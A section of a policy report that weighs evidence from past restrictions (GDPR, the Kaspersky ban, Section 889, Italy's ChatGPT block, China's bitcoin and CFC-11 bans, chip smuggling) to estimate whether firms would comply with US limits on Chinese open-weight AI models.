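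These results resemble those from Uruguay, where firms greatly overestimated their chance of a tax audit and paid the same tax whether the authority quoted high or low odds. The study does not show that enforcement is useless. Most directors thought detection likely, so it mainly compares managers who saw a high risk with those who saw a very high one. Some directors also told interviewers that their estimates were guesses, which would hide a real effect.

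Cloud hosts would probably resemble the nursing homes, because their managers would expect a regulator to find out what they were serving. Differences in their estimates of the chance of detection might then matter little. A firm that runs downloaded weights privately might put that chance at 1%, far below the nursing home directors' average estimates. The study gives no reason to expect such a firm to comply.

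### Conscience and colleagues

In scenario studies of corporate crime, managers read a short story about an offence and say how likely they would be to take part. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson published an early example, *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, in 1996. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, a 2013 paper by Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, summarises the earlier study as showing that the effect of a legal threat depends on personal characteristics such as the manager's morality. It also notes that legal punishment matters less in such studies once researchers take informal consequences into account.

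Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on whether American managers expected to take part in misconduct. It worked indirectly, by changing how ethical they thought the act was and what consequences they expected if others linked them to the misconduct but the law never punished them. Both of these affected managers' intentions, as did obedience to authority.

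Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues found a larger role for the law when they surveyed two groups of managers about environmental offences. The two most effective deterrents were credible legal sanctions and the prospect that people at the firm who mattered to the manager would find out.

A ban could therefore influence firms where nobody expects a fine, if it convinces managers that using the model is wrong or makes them worry about what colleagues would think. This is closer to the administration's idea of embarrassing firms than to Becker's theory. The effect would depend on why people think the rule exists. A security engineer who believes that a model could leak customer data may disapprove of a colleague who uses it, but one who thinks the rule exists to protect American AI companies from cheaper competitors probably will not.

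### Who hears about a fine

General deterrence works only if managers learn about other firms' penalties. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested whether managers do. They chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in press releases in 2000. One was a Louisiana chemical company that paid a $4.5 million penalty for leaking ozone-damaging gases. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and regions as the offenders.

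Only 42% of respondents recognised the case when the interviewer described it. Even so, 89% remembered at least one fine against another company, though their knowledge was vague. The median respondent could recall eight fines anywhere in the United States over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Among those who guessed the fine in the described case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount or less.

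News coverage may explain some of this. In a sample of 40 EPA press releases about penalties, only ten led to wide coverage. A case generally needed a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months to attract it. An agency that fined a small software firm $50,000 for using Kimi K3 might therefore deter few others unless it publicised the case itself. Coverage within the AI industry might be wider, since restrictions on Chinese models are already politically contested.

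About 63% of firms said they had at some time acted on news of a penalty against another company. Most had reviewed their compliance programmes, and 32% had installed new equipment. Larger firms and those that could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. But firms that thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have acted. This counts against the idea that news of a fine works by raising managers' estimate of their own chance of being caught and fined.

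Thornton and colleagues propose that news of a fine mainly reminds firms that already intend to comply to check that they are complying, and also reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught.

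A competitor's fine might remind a law firm to ask its vendor whether a product contains Chinese weights. It would be harder to reassure firms that comply that their rivals do too. A vendor might give up Qwen at a cost of $0.7 million a year and then suspect that a rival is running it privately. If no such rival is ever fined, the vendor concludes that complying has put it at a disadvantage, and it may go back to Qwen.

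### Hiding from the employer and hiding from the state

A firm may use a restricted model and hide it from regulators, or it may obey the rule while some of its employees use the model without telling their managers. A restriction can prevent the first kind of concealment without preventing the second.

Braithwaite and Makkai avoided this problem by studying small organisations with one powerful director. They warned that in larger companies, middle managers often decide to break the law without top managers knowing. Thornton and colleagues similarly attribute many environmental violations to staff who neglect or misunderstand a policy their company sincerely wants them to follow.

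A company worried about a fine might block a router's website, search staff laptops for model files, or dismiss someone as an example. The finding about informal discovery suggests that colleagues could matter as much as any of these measures, but only if they disapprove of using the model. An employee whose teammates all like the model would have little to fear from being discovered by them. An employee could also run a small model without leaving a charge on the company's account.

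The law also treats companies and employees differently. An employee who ignores a company policy may not be breaking any law, and a company may be liable for something its managers had forbidden. To learn whether a restriction works, researchers would therefore need to survey both companies and employees, and to ask employees which models they use as well as which policies they break.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees use Chinese models before a restriction, and 20 of those 100 work for companies that forbid it. After the restriction, many more companies forbid these models, and the number of users falls to 60, of whom 50 work for companies with a ban. Use has fallen by 40%, but the share of employees breaking company policy has risen from 2% to 5%. A headline about growing defiance would be accurate but would leave out the restriction's main effect, the drop in use.

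The opposite error is also possible. A company's lawyer who reports that it has stopped using Chinese models may be describing its policy rather than its practice. Employees may also give wrong answers if they don't know which model their software uses.

### What people leave out

Each of these surveys probably makes firms look somewhat more law-abiding than they are. When nursing-home directors disagreed with the inspectors' ratings, they usually thought the inspectors had been too harsh. In 12,710 ratings, there were only 55 cases where directors marked their own home down for something the inspectors had missed. The average gap was small, with directors scoring their homes 27.3 out of 31 and inspectors scoring them 26. But the directors had already seen the inspectors' scores and knew the interviewer had too, and a firm running a model in secret would face no such check.

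Refusals to take part are another source of error. Almost three-quarters of the chemical plants that Earnhart and Friesen approached declined, and large plants were more likely to answer than small ones. In contrast, 80% of the firms that Thornton and colleagues approached took part. In related interviews with electroplating firms in Washington and Ohio, the researchers found no sign that participating firms had better compliance records than the others. In a survey about restricted AI models, firms with something to hide would have a stronger reason to refuse.

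Thornton and colleagues made their questions less threatening by asking how likely the authorities were to catch some other plant that had committed the violation. They acknowledge that a law-abiding manager may therefore be estimating the risk for a careless competitor and not for their own firm.

Asking firms why they avoid Chinese models would raise the same difficulties. A manager asked whether legal risk influenced the choice can easily say yes, even if the firm never needed a Chinese model. Companies that sell security or compliance software also benefit from surveys showing that customers are worried, so their figures deserve less weight than those of independent researchers.

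A better survey would copy Earnhart and Friesen's design. Researchers could describe a restricted model and a lawful substitute to managers, then randomly vary the price difference, the fine, the chance of detection and whether an important customer had asked which model the firm used. Comparing the answers would show which factor most changed managers' stated choices, without asking them to explain their motives. The survey would still measure only intentions, and researchers would have to check those against what firms do after a real ban.

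## Measured effects of past restrictions on software and data

Researchers have measured what firms did after governments restricted software or data they were already using. None of these rules covered published model weights, but each resembles one of the proposals for AI. European data protection law applies to the firms that use the data, the American ban on Kaspersky applied to a supplier, and Section 889 of a 2018 defence act works through government contracts. Government orders led an AI company to switch off its own service in Italy in 2023 and worldwide in June 2026.

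### European websites after May 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how firms collect, store and share personal data. The European Union adopted it in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. National regulators enforce the law and issued few fines in 2018, so penalties that year were potentially severe but unlikely.

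A typical website uses outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos, and many of these vendors receive data that identifies the visitor. The visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so an outsider can count a site's vendors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018. Within a week of the EU starting to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the drop came between the scans of 23–24 May and 25–28 May. The researchers found no sign that sites had begun cutting vendors early, despite two years' notice.

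By December the average number of vendors per site had returned to its old level, although sites had restored only about a third of the vendor links they had cut. Most of the increase came from vendors that sites had not used before the deadline. Use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% at first and was still down 6% at the end of the year.

Johnson and colleagues could explain only part of the recovery. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and growth at that rate would account for about a fifth of the recovery. Consent pop-ups explained less than 2%. The researchers suspect that weak enforcement also mattered. Regulators did not fine websites over these practices until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities reported lacking the staff, money and technology they needed.

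Later events are consistent with that suspicion. Vendor use fell again in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry revised its standard for obtaining consent, and in spring 2021, when the French regulator set a deadline for websites. The regulator had fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million a few months before that deadline. But the researchers had no unaffected sites for comparison, so they trust their one-week estimate more than their later measurements.

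A rule that applied only to users of Chinese AI models could follow the same course. Firms might drop Kimi K3 the week the rule took effect, then go back to it or adopt another Chinese model after a year without fines. Researchers who measured only the first month would conclude that the rule had worked.

The size of the possible fine also seems to have affected which sites complied. Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the law sets the maximum fine by worldwide revenue. If two sites each earn €1 billion a year, one of them 5% from Europe and the other 90%, both face a maximum fine of €40 million. That is 80% of the first site's European revenue but only about 4% of the second's. Fines based on a firm's total revenue would similarly put more pressure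 on a large bank that used Qwen for one minor task than on a start-up whose whole product ran on it.

When websites dropped vendors, they tended to keep the largest ones. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% in the first week, because Google and Facebook lost fewer customers than their rivals. Under a partial restriction on open-weight models, cautious firms might similarly move to OpenAI or Anthropic rather than to smaller lawful suppliers of open models.

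### Less data in the cloud

The GDPR's effect on firms' use of cloud storage built up gradually and did not fade in the first two years. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used the records of a large cloud provider to compare about 16,000 firms operating only in Europe with a similar number operating only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. The European firms stored 12.9% less data than the American ones in the first year under the GDPR and 25.7% less in the second. The gap in computing grew from 7.8% to 15.4%. (The paper reads logarithmic estimates as percentages, and the exact storage figures are 12% and 23%.) European firms may still have stored more data each year, but with slower growth than American firms.

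Firms did little in advance here either. Demirer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to comply before May 2018.

Some firms could have moved data from this provider to a rival or to their own machines, as a firm might move a Chinese model from a router to its own servers. But the researchers found similar declines among firms that used no other cloud provider, and among start-ups, which seldom own much hardware. European firms were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud altogether. Relocation therefore probably explains little of the decline.

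The law made it more expensive to hold data, even for firms that were never inspected. Firms had to secure the data, keep records and answer customers' requests for deletion, and they were liable for any breach. Demirer and colleagues estimate that firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, this raised production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

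Manufacturers reduced storage by 40% in the second year, software firms by 25% and other service firms by 18%. One explanation the researchers offer is that data matters less to manufacturers, so they can more easily do without it. The equivalent for AI would be a factory giving up an open-weight model more readily than a software vendor would.

Smaller firms bore more of the burden. The estimated rise in the price of data was lower for large firms. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that visits to 6,387 websites had fallen by 4.9% after three months and 10.0% after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. The decline grew with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline. Visits measure what customers did, so the study is better evidence of which sites the law hurt than of which sites complied. Popular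 websites made deeper cuts in vendors than obscure ones in the first week, though they also added more back. A large firm has more to cut and more reason to expect a regulator's attention, but it can spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over more business.

### Rules that an inspector can check

The GDPR also governs privacy policies, the notices in which firms explain what they do with personal data. A policy must include certain information listed in the regulation and be easy to read. An official can check a policy against the list, but whether it is easy to read is a matter of opinion.

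Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, analysed more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, firms disclosed between 50% and 80% more, depending on the measure. Readability barely changed. One standard score got slightly worse and another slightly better, each by about a tenth as much as disclosure changed.

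The researchers explain this with a model in which a regulator with a small budget checks only the requirement where it is more likely to prove a violation. Firms expect this and neglect the other requirement. Germany has 16 state data protection authorities with different budgets, which allowed a partial test. In states with better-funded authorities, readability declined less, while disclosure was no greater. Other differences between the states could have contributed, but the pattern fits the model's prediction.

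These results suggest that if American companies had to disclose their use of Chinese models, most would probably put some statement on their websites, because anyone can see whether it is there. Ganglmair and colleagues counted what the policies contained but did not check whether it was true, and a false statement about a self-hosted model would be much harder to detect than a missing one. Firms would probably comply poorly with a rule that depended on vague terms such as "sensitive use", as they did with the readability requirement, unless the regulator had enough money to enforce it.

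### Kaspersky in the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its ban on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in June 2024. According to BIS's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition*, the company could not sign new American customers from 20 July. From 29 September it could not send updates to existing ones, and nobody could resell its antivirus software or build it into other products. Sellers who ignored the ban faced "civil and criminal penalties", according to Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024). BIS urged users to switch but stated that those who kept using the software would face no penalties, only the security risk.

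Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' cybersecurity, measured the ban's effect by tracking contact with Kaspersky's update servers. Kaspersky's software contacts these servers regularly, and Bitsight can match many of the internet addresses involved to particular organisations. In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott reported that 2,540 American organisations were contacting the servers before the deadline, including 238 companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms by revenue. On 30 November, two months after the deadline, more than 1,000 American organisations were still contacting them. Umbelino and Olcott calculated in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* that 58% of the organisations seen earlier in the year had stopped.

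The remaining 42% were not breaking the law, so the figure measures how many users will ignore strong official advice after their supplier has left the market. It may overstate real use, because a forgotten installation can keep checking for updates that never arrive, and Bitsight acknowledges that some contacts may come from security researchers studying Kaspersky. Some of the decline involved no decision by customers, because in September Kaspersky replaced its software on American customers' machines with another product, UltraAV, without warning them. Bitsight also sells services that help companies find such software, so it benefits from concern about remaining use.

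Use of Kaspersky fell at least as much where there was no ban. Worldwide, the number of organisations contacting its servers dropped from almost 22,000 in April 2024 to about 8,000 in November, a fall of 64%. In Germany, where the government had only warned against the software, it fell by 69%. German officials had issued that warning in 2022, so the organisations still using Kaspersky in April 2024 had already ignored it for two years, and their leaving does not show that a warning works better than a ban. Umbelino and Olcott instead credit the American ban, which is plausible because a global company would often choose one antivirus product for all its offices. However, they had no group of unaffected organisations to compare them with.

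An earlier American ban applied to users. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products, and Congress wrote the ban into the defence act for fiscal 2018. Six years later, Bitsight still saw several federal organisations contacting Kaspersky's servers. Some of them may have been studying the software, but the finding suggests that even a government can struggle to track what runs on its own computers.

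The Kaspersky ban is a good precedent for a rule on AI hosts and routers, which are in the same position as Kaspersky's resellers. A regulator could forbid them to offer a model from a fixed date. The ban is a poor guide to how firms with their own copies would respond. Antivirus software loses much of its value without regular updates, while downloaded weights work as well in a year as they do today. A self-hosted model also does not need to connect to any outside server, so a company like Bitsight could not count the remaining users.

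### Section 889 and the threat of losing contracts

Section 889 uses the government's buying power instead of fines. It bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications and surveillance equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of its systems, even in work unrelated to the government. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, certify the result, and report any banned equipment they find later. A contractor that lies in its certification risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

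In the compliance inequality, Section 889 works mainly through E, the expected loss of contracts. It also raises p, because every employee who knows about a hidden Huawei router has a financial reason to report it. The restriction on Chinese AI now in force for the Defense Department is narrower, applying to what the department uses or acquires. If Congress copied the broader half of Section 889, a defence contractor whose marketing staff used Qwen would have to stop using it or give up its contracts.

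The effect of Section 889 is hard to measure. The certifications record only what contractors told the government, and outsiders cannot count the routers in contractors' offices the way Bitsight counted contacts with Kaspersky's servers. The case that contract penalties produce lasting change therefore rests more on the law's design and economic theory than on measurement.

Rural telephone carriers removed Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks under a programme separate from Section 889. The government helped pay for the replacements, which lowered G, the carriers' gain from keeping their old equipment. None of the current proposals would subsidise firms that switch from Chinese to American open models.

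### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The order applied to OpenAI, which cut off Italian users and restored the service in late April after answering the authority's objections. People in Italy could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Guides to doing this soon appeared online.

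The first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban suggested a sharp but brief disruption. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. But only 2.4% of these developers published a release on an average day, and the study's other measures of their output showed no significant change.

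Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and reached different conclusions. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they got slightly less done on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. That effect also shrank within days. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, so researchers disagree even on whether output went up or down.

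The evidence on evasion is also weaker than the first paper suggested. That paper reported significant increases in Google searches about VPNs and in the use of Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from. The 2024 version calls the evidence of circumvention tentative. *Beyond Code* also reports more searches for VPNs, but notes that the figures cover all internet users in Italy. A search does not show that someone used a VPN, let alone that a firm approved of it. Many developers had less reason to evade the ban because it did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

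An American ban on hosting Kimi K3 would be easier to get around if it applied only to American hosts. A developer could open an account with a host in another country, and would need a VPN only if that host blocked American customers. Payments to the host would still leave a record, which a company that wanted to obey the ban could find in an employee's expenses.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

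On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for all its customers. After two weeks it received permission to offer Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July (Kitson 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*).

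Use of Chinese models rose quickly during those weeks. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that OpenRouter customers sent 25 trillion tokens to Chinese models in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than they sent to American models. Chinese models therefore received about 64% of the tokens sent to the two countries' models. These figures cover all OpenRouter customers, not only the American firms in the headline. Among American companies, the Chinese share of all tokens on OpenRouter had peaked at 46% in the figures Nolan reported, so American firms moved less than the headline suggests.

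Other factors were also pushing customers toward Chinese models. These models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 in mid-June, within days of the order, and it ranked fifth among about 500 models in one set of tests. GLM and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's newest models. Companies that publicly explained their decisions mostly mentioned money. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on 27 June that Chinese models and other measures had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Lindy also moved to DeepSeek to save money.

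The suspension is one likely cause of the surge among several, but because these changes came so close together, the monthly totals cannot show how much of it the suspension caused. Researchers with access to OpenRouter's records could compare customers who had relied on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 with similar customers who had not, and check whether the first group went back to Anthropic once it restored the models.

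Token counts also exaggerate how much business moved to Chinese models. At a twentieth of the price, 25 trillion Chinese tokens cost as much as 1.25 trillion tokens from Anthropic's newest models. According to the Ramp figures Nolan reported, American firms were not spending less on Anthropic in July. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said companies were trying different models for different tasks and had not abandoned American ones wholesale (Sataua 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*).

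The episode shows how fast some firms can replace one model with another, but not whether they would defy a ban. Anthropic's models are closed, so when the company switched them off, no customer had a copy to keep using in secret. Firms were also moving to cheaper models, whereas a ban on Chinese models would mean moving to more expensive ones, so they would have reason to switch more slowly. A vendor that had trained Qwen on its own documents would also take longer to switch than an OpenRouter customer, because it would have to repeat that training on a lawful model and test the result.

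KrASIA reports that the order made firms more worried about losing access to hosted services at short notice. If there were talk of a ban on hosting Chinese models, a firm with that worry might download the weights while it still could. A regulator could then no longer see the firm's use of the models.

### Where the change lasted

These cases differ too much for a formal comparison, but the cost to a firm of carrying on as before partly explains the results.

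| Restriction | Who had to obey | Cost of carrying on as before | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, website vendors | Websites | A small chance of a fine | Back to the old level after six months |
| GDPR, stored data | Firms holding personal data | Security, record-keeping and liability for breaches | About a quarter below American firms in the second year |
| Kaspersky ban | The supplier and its resellers | Antivirus software without updates | 58% of American users gone after two months |
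| Section 889 | Agencies and their contractors | Possible loss of federal contracts | No reliable count |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | OpenAI | The trouble of using a VPN | Effects on output faded within days, and the block ended after four weeks |
| June 2026 order | Anthropic | Not possible | Rapid growth in Chinese models, with several causes |

Websites could add vendors again at little risk, and within six months the average site used as many as before. Firms that stored personal data had to pay for security and record-keeping every month, whether or not a regulator inspected them. Kaspersky's customers had a product that got worse over time. In the last two cases, the orders binding the supplier had an immediate effect, but neither stayed in full force long enough to show a lasting one.

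Good substitutes made each change easier. Kaspersky's customers could buy antivirus software from many other companies, and Italian programmers could still use Copilot. Use fell less where the restricted input was harder to replace, as data was for software firms.

A ban on hosting Chinese models would raise the cost of continuing to use them much more for some firms than for others. Few firms could afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 themselves at full capacity, so most of its customers would switch to another hosted model. A firm using a small version of Qwen could run it on a single rented server for little more than it paid before. Unlike Kaspersky's customers, it could also download new versions for as long as Alibaba kept publishing them.

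## Documented cases of business continuing in secret

Some bans have driven a business into hiding instead of ending it. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have documented a few such cases closely enough to show roughly how much activity continued, how outsiders discovered it and whether it stopped. Two of the best documented are bitcoin mining and the use of a banned chemical in China. Two others, AI chip smuggling and American products built on undisclosed Chinese models, are closer to the proposed restrictions.

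### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to update the currency's shared ledger, and the winners earn new bitcoins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had three-quarters of the network's computing power in 2019 and about 44% in May 2021. China banned mining that June. According to the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the country's reported share fell to zero in July and August, rose to 22.3% in September and was 21.1% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

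Cambridge's estimate that Bitcoin mining in China had fallen to zero was almost certainly wrong. The estimates rely on data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, about where their members appear to connect from. Miners can disguise their location, and the researchers noted that Germany and Ireland had persistently high shares although neither is known to have significant mining. They also doubted that anyone could have built enough hidden sites within a month to explain the later rebound in China's share. They concluded that many Chinese miners had probably kept working while appearing to be abroad, and had stopped disguising their country once they felt safer.

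The ban still had a large effect. Total computing power can be estimated from how quickly the network adds blocks to its ledger, so miners cannot hide it by disguising their location. Computing power fell to less than a third of its pre-ban level in late June 2021, then almost fully recovered by December as miners set up abroad. Many miners had therefore stopped or moved, while others stayed and hid. Anyone relying on location data in August would have concluded that every miner had complied.

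Chinese mining has since grown along with the rest of the industry. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the country had returned to third place in Bitcoin mining, with 14% of global computing power. Miners were using cheap electricity and surplus data centres in provinces such as Xinjiang. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* puts China's capacity at about 145 exahashes per second, a measure of computing power. That is almost five times Cambridge's figure for September 2021, although China's share of the global total had fallen.

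The two series are not strictly comparable because the newer estimate comes from Luxor, a mining services company that combines pool data with evidence on machine sales and software. A manufacturer's accounts also suggest that mining has revived, although the ban remains officially in force. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

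### CFC-11, a banned chemical found in the air

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, in refrigerators and to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, countries agreed to end production by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the atmosphere to fall steadily. By 2013 the decline had slowed.

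Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues traced the extra emissions by combining readings from South Korea and Japan with models of how air moves. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the networks, gives the emissions before, during and after the violation in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

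| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 2014–2017 | about 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the source on the ground. It found 25 factories through internet searches and spoke to owners or operators at 21. According to UPI (2018), 18 of the 21 freely admitted using CFC-11. Producers and traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry still used it because it was cheaper and better than the legal alternatives.

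Government inspectors found the gas at far fewer companies. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reported in the state newspaper China Daily that the environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found the gas in raw materials at only ten. That is under 1%, compared with 86% of the factories EIA spoke to. EIA had sought out likely users, and the ministry's campaign followed EIA's report, so some companies had time to stop or hide their stock. Euronews (2018) reported that the ministry had acknowledged in August 2018 that illegal producers typically concealed their operations. Yet in 2019 a centre under the ministry told China Daily that large-scale use was "impossible" because sales of lawful foaming agents matched the industry's output.

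In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated that world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. They attribute the fall, which came before the pandemic, to enforcement in China and elsewhere. Emissions from eastern China were already falling in 2018, the year scientists and EIA publicised the violation, so some producers may have stopped before the publicity.

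Inspectors seized only 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 at the two illegal production sites they destroyed in that campaign, so many of the producers and users who stopped must have done so without being caught. Similarly, after one American paper mill was fined, violations fell at others. But in China the threat came with international attention and a nationwide campaign, so no one can isolate the effect of punishment.

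China's first prosecution for ozone-depleting gases suggests that the penalties alone were a weak deterrent. Minghe Insulation Materials used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years, according to EIA's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. The authorities fined the company 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan in profit, and one employee received a ten-month jail sentence. If the confiscated profit was the company's entire gain, getting caught cost it 2.1 million yuan. A similar company would then expect to come out ahead financially unless it thought its chance of getting caught was above two-thirds.

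Outside detection mattered because neither the factories nor the inspectors could control what the instruments measured. Scientists in other countries did not need any Chinese company's cooperation to establish that the treaty was being broken, or to check whether emissions fell after officials announced a crackdown. Rigby told Morton (2019), in *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China*, that without the atmospheric records "we would have no idea that new production was occurring". The method fails where there are no instruments, and the monitoring networks barely cover India, South America and Africa. Scientists have not identified the source of the rest of the global increase.

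A firm that runs an AI model on its own servers leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure.

### AI chips, smuggled and rented

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Estimates of how many are smuggled in vary widely because they depend on scattered reports from traders, customs records and court files. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000.

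Prosecutions cover a small part of the estimated smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,300 chips, or roughly 4% of the median estimate for 2024. The shipments continued into 2025, so the case's share of any one year's smuggling would be smaller.

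Reports link the Chinese company Megaspeed to $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The diversion to China is unproven, but if it happened, one buyer could account for far more chips than many small smugglers.

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting computing time in another country. A rule about shipments does not cover this well, because no chip crosses the Chinese border. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement applied to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, wherever the chips were going. It did not order legitimate data-centre operators to stop their existing business.

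On 15 November 2026 BIS issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them. It is too early to measure the rule's effect.

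Chinese buyers can also get some chips lawfully. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licences for certain exports to China, on conditions that include laboratory testing and a limit on shipments of each product to half of what the seller ships to American customers. Lawful supply reduces the profit from smuggling only for the chips it covers.

If the US banned American companies from hosting Kimi K3, customers could turn to hosts abroad. The chip rule deals with a similar problem by making data centres check their customers, and data centres have reason to cooperate because American companies control much of the chip supply they need. A foreign host that already had its chips and sold access to Kimi K3 would have less reason to cooperate.

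### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

In March 2026 the American coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model it presented as its own frontier-level work. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot. VentureBeat reported that a developer noticed within hours, after finding the original model's name in traffic from Cursor's software.

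Moonshot then congratulated Cursor publicly. Its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named the base model and explained that the company had chosen it after testing its coding knowledge and how efficiently it ran, then trained it further on code and simulated programming tasks.

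Cursor left out Kimi K2.5's name, but it was not concealing the use of a restricted model. No general American ban covered Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot had approved the arrangement. Cursor also had an ordinary commercial reason for the omission, because a company looks more like a serious AI laboratory if customers think it built the whole model. The case therefore cannot show that firms would defy a ban.

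The Cursor case shows that customers may learn of a Chinese base model only by chance. If the proposed disclosure rule had been in force and had covered derivative models, Cursor's announcement could have been a violation. The developer found the base model's name easily because Cursor had left it visible. A vendor with a legal reason to hide the base model would remove the name, and an investigator would have to infer the model's origin.

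### Licence terms that disappear downstream

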